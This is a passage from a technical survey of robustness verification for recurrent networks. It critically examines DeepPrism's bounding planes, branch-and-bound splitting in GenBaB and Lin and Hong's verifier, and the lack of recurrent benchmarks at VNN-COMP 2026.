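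Lin and colleagues set $\alpha$ by trying every value from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.001 and keeping the one with the highest average bound on the margin. They do not say which inputs they used, so they may have tuned $\alpha$ on the same images they report results for.

The chosen weight has an odd consequence if the formula is taken literally. These are the scores of three pairs of planes on the rectangle above:

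| Pair of planes | $H$ | $S$ | $0.674H + 0.326S$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least volume | 0.052 | 1.10 | 0.394 |
| Horizontal | 0.403 | 0 | 0.272 |
| Lowest score | 0.239 | 0.33 | 0.268 |

The formula gives plain intervals a better (lower) score than the pair of planes with the least volume. For any weight up to two thirds, horizontal planes have the lowest score on every rectangle, because tilting a plane reduces $H$ by at most half of what it adds to $S$. The chosen weight is only just above two thirds, and the planes with the lowest score have an average gap more than four times the smallest possible.

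This does not fit the paper's explanation, in which DeepPrism reduces the surface area while keeping the volume roughly the same. Flat planes could still help, since a plane's slopes multiply the error carried over from earlier time steps. Alternatively, the code may average the corner differences instead of adding them. With an average over each plane's four corners, the same weight would select $0.044o + 0.467c + 0.010$, the flattest of the equally tight lower planes. Running the released code on this rectangle would show which explanation is right.

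### The planes still need an offset

DeepPrism's constraints require the planes to be valid at every point of the rectangle. A linear program can enforce this only at finitely many points, even if an exact volume replaces the sampled objective.

On the rectangle above, checking only the four corners is enough for the lower plane, as it was for Prover's, but not for the upper plane. Among the upper planes that pass the corner check, $0.126o + 0.467c - 0.022$ has the lowest value at the rectangle's centre, but it falls up to 0.015 below the surface. Checking more points would reduce the violation but not rule it out.

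DeepPrism therefore still needs Prover's offset step or a solver check like LinSyn's. Lin and colleagues describe the offset step when they explain Prover but not when they describe DeepPrism, and if DeepPrism's code omits it, the certificates are not proofs.

### Results on sliced digits

Lin and colleagues compared single planes on 100 correctly classified images of handwritten digits. Every pixel could change by up to 0.012, and any proof that took more than 120 seconds counted as a failure. All four networks had 32 hidden units per layer.

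| Frames | LSTM layers | Prover | DeepPrism | Running time, Prover | Running time, DeepPrism |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 45% | 83% | 1.5 s | 1.8 s |
| 4 | 2 | 49% | 68% | 3.0 s | 3.6 s |
| 4 | 3 | 25% | 59% | 4.6 s | 5.3 s |
| 7 | 1 | 14% | 53% | 2.7 s | 3.0 s |

DeepPrism proves more images robust on every network but takes 12% to 22% longer to run. Its gains are much larger on images than on speech and text, where its single planes mostly added a few percentage points.

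However, Prover's 45% looks low, because Ryou and colleagues certified 89% of images in their own experiments, at a radius of 0.010 and for a network of the same size. Either the two networks are the same and Prover's share halved when the radius grew by a fifth, or they are different and the new one may be unusually hard for Prover.

The advantage nearly disappears when both verifiers mix several planes and tune the weights. Lin and colleagues say that the choice of fitting method then makes no significant difference, because tuning reduces its effect. But in an appendix caption, they say that DeepPrism's lead widens as perturbations grow.

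### Cutting the rectangle more finely

Lin and colleagues tested mixtures based on eight divisions of the rectangle, from Prover's triangles to a four-by-four grid. For the two-layer network, the grid raised the share of images proved robust at radius 0.020 from 20% with four triangles to 64%. The other networks gained less at that radius:

| Frames | Layers | Hidden units | Radius 0.014, 4 triangles | Radius 0.014, 16 rectangles | Radius 0.020, 4 triangles | Radius 0.020, 16 rectangles |
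|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 32 | 70% | 72% | 23% | 23% |
| 4 | 2 | 32 | 72% | 96% | 20% | 64% |
| 4 | 3 | 32 | 49% | 83% | 9% | 15% |
| 4 | 1 | 64 | 75% | 81% | 25% | 38% |
| 4 | 1 | 128 | 82% | 88% | 27% | 38% |
| 7 | 1 | 32 | 20% | 32% | 1% | 3% |

Finer divisions help most in networks with several LSTM layers and barely help in the smallest network. The smallest network is probably robust on many of the images that remain unproved at 0.020, since the attacks by Ko and colleagues on an LSTM of the same size needed changes of about 0.25 on average.

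The shape of the surface explains part of this limit. On a rectangle where both inputs are positive, only the corners restrict the lower plane. Two lower planes are enough, because at every point one of them is as high as any valid plane can be. Cutting such a rectangle into more pieces adds no useful lower planes, so Prover's five candidates in the worked cell included only two different lower planes. Finer pieces can still add useful upper planes, which touch the curved surface in different places.

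The extra running time for the two-layer network is uncertain. The six times listed for sixteen rectangles were probably copied by mistake, since they all also appear in the results for the 128-unit network with four rectangles. The reported times are 22 seconds with four triangles and 38 with sixteen rectangles, a factor of 1.7. On the other five networks, the finest division took 2.3 to 2.9 times as long as four triangles at the same radius.

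Tuning does not always make good use of the extra planes. On the 7-frame network, DeepPrism proved 53% of images robust at a radius of 0.012 using single planes. Using mixtures based on two triangles, only 37% or 38% were proved robust at the smaller radius of 0.011, although the tuning could have put nearly all the weight on the plane for the whole rectangle. Either the tuning stopped at poor weights, or the two experiments differed in some other way.

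### Tuned McCormick planes do as well

Lin and colleagues compared DeepPrism only with RNN-Guard and Prover, which both fit planes to the whole expression. *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities* compares Prover with α,β-CROWN, which bounds the parts of the expression separately. Using tuned McCormick planes and no splitting, α,β-CROWN outperformed Prover on Prover's own 7-frame network. The paper also tests LSTMs on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, using 100 inputs per network that plain CROWN could not certify and attacks could not break. α,β-CROWN verified 16 inputs for the network with 32 hidden units and 9 for the one with 64, while Prover verified 8 and 3.

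On a 7-frame network of the same size, DeepPrism's finest mixture verified 92% of images at radius 0.008 and 71% at 0.011. α,β-CROWN verified 82% at 0.010, which falls between the two. Fitting planes to the whole expression therefore has no clear advantage over McCormick planes when a verifier tunes both, although nobody has run DeepPrism and α,β-CROWN on the same images.

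## 2024 to 2026: splitting hidden units and gates when one pass fails

When a proof fails, a verifier can split a hidden unit by dividing its range into two parts and trying to prove robustness for each part separately. The range is narrower in each part, so the unit's bounding lines fit more closely. If both proofs succeed, the network is robust, because every allowed input belongs to at least one part. Prover and DeepPrism also divide ranges into pieces, but only to find more candidate planes for a single proof.

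### What one split changes

Splitting a ReLU at zero helps the most, because the function is linear on each side and needs no relaxation. In a recurrent network, reducing the error in the hidden state at step 1 also narrows the ranges and shrinks the gaps at every later step.

In the earlier example of two identical ReLU units with $w = 1$, splitting the first input at zero improved the three-step bound on $b - a$ from $-1.85$ to $-1.50$ in the worse of the two cases. About half of that gain comes from redrawing the lines for steps 2 and 3. With the old lines, the verifier would prove a bound of only $-1.68$.

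A later split is sometimes better than an early one. Splitting both units at step 3 instead takes four cases and gives $-1.14$ in the worst of them, because step 3 adds the largest gap. But the two units in this example do not feed each other. In a trained network, an early unit usually affects every unit at every later step, while splitting a unit at the last step removes only that unit's gap. Which effect is larger depends on the weights, so the verifier needs a way to choose where to split.

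### Using the condition that defines a case

Redrawing the lines for a case does not restrict the inputs to that case. When the first pre-activation of one of the two units, $x_1$, is at least 0, the hidden state is $x_1$ and the next pre-activation is $x_1 + x_2$. Minimizing this over the original ball, where $x_1$ can be $-1$, gives $-2$, which is worse than the bound of $-1.5$ before the split. The true minimum in this case is $-1$.

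To use the condition $x_1 \ge 0$, the verifier subtracts a multiple of it:

$$x_1 + x_2 \;\ge\; x_1 + x_2 - \beta x_1 \qquad \text{for any } \beta \ge 0.$$

With $\beta = 1$, the right-hand side is $x_2$, which is at least $-1$, so the bound is now exact. The verifier α,β-CROWN, whose β refers to such multipliers, tunes them by gradient descent.

### Exponential growth and branch and bound

Splitting $k$ units can produce $2^k$ cases. A vanilla RNN with 64 hidden units has 2,048 units when unrolled over 32 time steps, and splitting 20 of them can produce more than a million cases.

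Branch and bound keeps the number of cases down by splitting only those that are still unproved. The verifier starts with a list containing one case, the whole ball. It removes a case from the list, splits it in two, computes bounds for both new cases, and adds any it can't prove to the list. The proof is complete when the list is empty. Bunel, Turkaslan and colleagues (2019) showed in *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* that several earlier verifiers are special cases of this method.

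*Closing the Loop* (2026), a paper on neural networks in feedback systems, explains that a verifier can split either the input region or the network's internal values. When an input has hundreds of pixels, halving the range of one usually changes little, so the two methods below split internal values.

### How GenBaB picks a unit

*Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities* introduced GenBaB, which extends branch and bound from ReLU to sigmoid, tanh, products and other operations. GenBaB first tries a proof with tuned bounds and splits only if that fails. It is now part of α,β-CROWN.

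Computing the new bound for every possible split would take too long, so GenBaB estimates it. Suppose back-substitution has reached a value $y$ inside the network and the margin is at least $Ay + c$. Splitting the range of $y$ changes the lines that bound the operations taking $y$ as input, which changes $A$ and $c$. GenBaB has stored lower and upper linear bounds on $y$ in terms of the network's input from its first pass. It substitutes one of these for $y$, depending on the sign of $A$, and so skips the layers between $y$ and the input. The minimum of the resulting expression over the input ball is its estimate for that part of the range.

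An older scoring rule for ReLU networks ignored the term $Ay$. On a feedforward network with sine activations, GenBaB verified 9 of 100 inputs with an adapted version of that rule and 56 with its own rule. The paper does not report this comparison for LSTMs.

### Where to cut the range

Zero is the natural split point for ReLU, but often a poor one for smooth functions. GenBaB chooses the point $p$ that leaves the least area between the upper and lower lines of the two parts:

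$$\int_l^p \left(\text{upper}_1 - \text{lower}_1\right)dy + \int_p^u \left(\text{upper}_2 - \text{lower}_2\right)dy.$$

For tanh on $[-1, 3]$, the best pair of lines encloses an area of 2.58. Splitting the interval at 0 reduces the total area to 1.30. Splitting at 1 instead reduces it to 0.39, because the flat end of the curve then gets its own pair of lines.

GenBaB computes the best splitting points in advance for a grid of possible ranges, stores them in a table, and looks up the nearest entry during a proof. The table took 761 seconds to compute for an LSTM and 55 seconds for a tanh network, but the same table works for every input to a given network. An inaccurate entry cannot make a proof invalid, because the two parts of the split still cover the whole range.

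### Splitting a factor of a product

GenBaB splits the ranges of an operation's inputs rather than the operation itself. In an LSTM, splitting the range of a cell state tightens the bounds on both the next forget-gate product and the tanh applied to that state, so GenBaB chooses the split point by adding up the gaps that remain between the linear bounds for both.

Splitting never makes the bounds on a product exact, because the average gap between the best planes is proportional to the width of each factor's range, so halving one range only halves the gap. For a gate value in $[0.27, 0.73]$ and a cell state in $[1, 3]$, the average gap is 0.46 without splitting, 0.23 with two cases and 0.12 with four. For a ReLU, two cases are enough to reduce the gap to zero. The midpoint is always the best place to split a product alone, but the best point may be elsewhere when the same cell state also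 goes through a tanh.

### Small gains on LSTMs

GenBaB had 300 seconds per input. The table gives the number of inputs verified for three LSTMs and, for comparison, two vision transformers. The photographs are again only those that plain CROWN could not verify. The last column counts the inputs that attacks failed to break, which is an upper bound on the number any sound verifier could verify.

| Network | No splitting | Splitting ReLUs only | GenBaB | Limit from attacks |
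|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, digits, 7 frames, 32 units | 82 | no ReLUs | 84 | 98 |
| LSTM, photographs, 4 frames, 32 units | 16 | no ReLUs | 20 | 100 |
| LSTM, photographs, 4 frames, 64 units | 9 | no ReLUs | 14 | 100 |
| Transformer, 1 layer, 3 heads | 1 | 47 | 49 | 67 |
| Transformer, 2 layers, 6 heads | 7 | 55 | 56 | 69 |

Splitting raised the number of verified inputs by two to five on the LSTMs and by about fifty on the transformers. The transformers also contain products, but nearly all of their gain came from splitting ReLUs, so their results are weak evidence that splitting products works well.

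The lack of ReLUs cannot fully explain the LSTM results, because splitting raised the number of verified inputs from 4 to 60 on the network with sine activations. Another possible cause is that GenBaB, to save time, updates only the range of the value it has just split and leaves all later ranges as they were in the first pass. In the two-unit example, this shortcut loses at least half of the gain from an early split. It may matter more for LSTMs than for shallow feedforward networks, but the paper does not test a version that recomputes the later ranges.

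### Splitting in temporal order

Lin and Hong do recompute them. Their verifier begins with POPQORN's bounds and, if the proof fails, finds the units whose pre-activation range contains zero. It ranks these units with SHAP, which estimates how much each value contributes to a network's output. Here the output is the correct class's score, and the estimates come from gradients at randomly perturbed copies of the input.

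The verifier keeps the five highest-ranked units and splits them from the earliest time step to the latest, recomputing the bounds for all later steps after each split. An early split may save later ones by completing the proof or by narrowing a later unit's range so that it no longer contains zero. If the verifier always split all five units, the order would not affect the final cases. The limit is 31 splits, which is enough to split all five units in every branch and produce 32 cases.

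Lin and Hong illustrate this with invented numbers for a two-step network and $\varepsilon = 0.05$. Unit 2 at step 1 has the range $[-0.04, 0.09]$, and unit 4 at step 2 has the range $[-0.02, 0.05]$. Without splitting, the correct class has a lower bound of 0.18 and the strongest rival an upper bound of 0.21, so the proof fails. SHAP ranks the step-1 unit higher, so the verifier splits that one:

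| Case | Lower bound, correct class | Upper bound, strongest rival |
|---|---|---|
| No split | 0.18 | 0.21 |
| Step-1 unit at or above zero | 0.23 | 0.19 |
| Step-1 unit at or below zero | 0.27 | 0.17 |

Both cases now pass, and the verifier never has to split the unit at step 2.

The ranking measures how much each unit contributes to the score, which can differ from how much splitting the unit would tighten the bound. A unit with a large contribution can still have a tiny relaxation gap, and splitting it then barely tightens the bound. The ranking also leaves out the rival classes, whose upper bounds matter just as much. GenBaB's score estimates the improvement in the bound directly. Lin and Hong measure how long the SHAP scores take to compute but do not compare them with a random choice or a ranking by gap size, so their results do not show how much the attribution helps.

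They also describe no multipliers like those in α,β-CROWN. A split changes the range of the chosen unit and the bounds of later steps, but the verifier seems to keep optimizing over the whole original ball. If so, the case with a positive ReLU can have looser bounds than before the split, as in the example with $x_1 + x_2$. The proofs remain valid, but the experiments would then understate what splitting can achieve.

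For LSTMs, Lin and Hong choose the split point with the same area measure as GenBaB. They point out that the best split never leaves more area than no split, because splitting at either end of the range changes nothing. As with Prover's planes, though, a smaller area does not guarantee a better margin.

### Recovery against sequence length

The experiments use the first 50 test inputs of each dataset and let every frame change within a Euclidean ball. For each input, Lin and Hong raise $\varepsilon$ from 0.005 towards 0.1 in steps of 0.001 until verification without splitting fails. They then retry with splitting at that $\varepsilon$ and count the input as recovered if the proof succeeds. The table shows how many of the 50 inputs were recovered for vanilla RNNs that read CIFAR-10 photographs as sequences.

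| Time steps | ReLU, 16 units | ReLU, 64 units | Tanh, 16 units | Tanh, 64 units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 24 | 32 | 35 | 30 |
| 12 | 16 | 26 | 34 | 15 |
| 24 | 16 | 12 | 21 | 11 |
| 32 | 18 | 12 | 16 | 4 |

Recovery drops as inputs get longer in all four networks, though not with every increase in length. On pen strokes with 30 to 45 points, the tanh network with 128 units never recovered more than three inputs. Lin and Hong attribute the decline to the fixed number of splits, and five units are indeed a tiny fraction of the 2,048 unit copies in a 64-unit network with 32 time steps.

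The LSTMs read handwritten digits. Many inputs never failed on the shortest sequences, so this table gives both the number recovered and the number that failed without splitting:

| Time steps | 4 units | 8 units | 16 units | 32 units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 of 44 | 22 of 40 | 23 of 27 | 14 of 16 |
| 2 | 19 of 50 | 38 of 49 | 32 of 43 | 23 of 34 |
| 4 | 24 of 50 | 23 of 50 | 24 of 50 | 18 of 50 |
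| 7 | 11 of 50 | 15 of 50 | 8 of 50 | 8 of 50 |

The paper describes recovery as peaking at two steps, which is true for three of the four widths. With 16 or 32 units, however, it peaks there only because more inputs fail at two steps than at one. The share of failures recovered falls with every increase in length, from 85% to 16% with 16 units and from 88% to 16% with 32.

A recovery can be a very small improvement. If the unsplit proof succeeded at the previous $\varepsilon$, splitting may have raised the certified radius by less than 0.001. If it failed at the first value, 0.005, it is unknown how far it was from succeeding. Certified radii shrink with length, so more of the long sequences probably fail at 0.005 by a wide margin. The fixed starting point could therefore account for part of the decline, but the paper does not report the $\varepsilon$ at which each input failed.

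The baseline bounds the class scores separately and does not tune its lines. Bounding the margin directly, or tuning the lines as α,β-CROWN does before its first split, might have verified some of the recovered inputs in one pass, without splitting. GenBaB's gains look smaller partly because it starts from those stronger bounds.

Lin and Hong list several limits. The vanilla RNNs have at most 128 hidden units, and the LSTMs have at most 32 units and seven steps. All results are for Euclidean balls and one schedule of $\varepsilon$. The SHAP ranking depends on random samples, and a larger budget might recover more inputs but would take longer. Splitting was slower than the unsplit verifier in every configuration, especially for tanh, where each case still needs new bounding lines instead of becoming exact.

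### No recurrent benchmark in the 2026 competition

Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that the best tools in this annual competition again combined branch and bound with linear bounds on graphics processors. α,β-CROWN came first of 13 tools.

The competition offers almost no evidence about recurrent networks. The report gives the network type for 26 of the 30 sets of problems, and none of those is recurrent. Some of these sets involve sequences. One uses convolutional networks to predict the remaining life of aircraft parts from sensor readings over time. Another classifies sentences, but a separate language model first turns each sentence into a single vector.

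The other four sets have no description yet. Two are variants of a feedforward benchmark for aircraft collision avoidance, and one concerns cruise control. The fourth shares its name with *Smart Turn Multimodal*, a model that predicts from sound and video whether a speaker has finished talking. The model's listed architecture combines a transformer for audio with a convolutional network for video and has no recurrent layer. If the benchmark uses the same model, it is not recurrent either.

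α,β-CROWN, PyRAT and NNV, which placed first, third and fifth, are the only tools whose descriptions mention recurrent networks. PyRAT uses zonotopes, and NNV uses the star sets of Tran and colleagues. No description mentions LSTMs, although the GenBaB experiments show that α,β-CROWN can verify them. The rankings don't measure how well any of the three tools handles recurrence.

A recurrent benchmark would also help expose false proofs. The competition awards 10 points for a correct answer and deducts 150 for a wrong one, and its organizers run every reported counterexample through the original network. RnnVerify and RNN-Guard both reported robustness results that conflict with counterexamples or attacks, and no such check has settled either disagreement.
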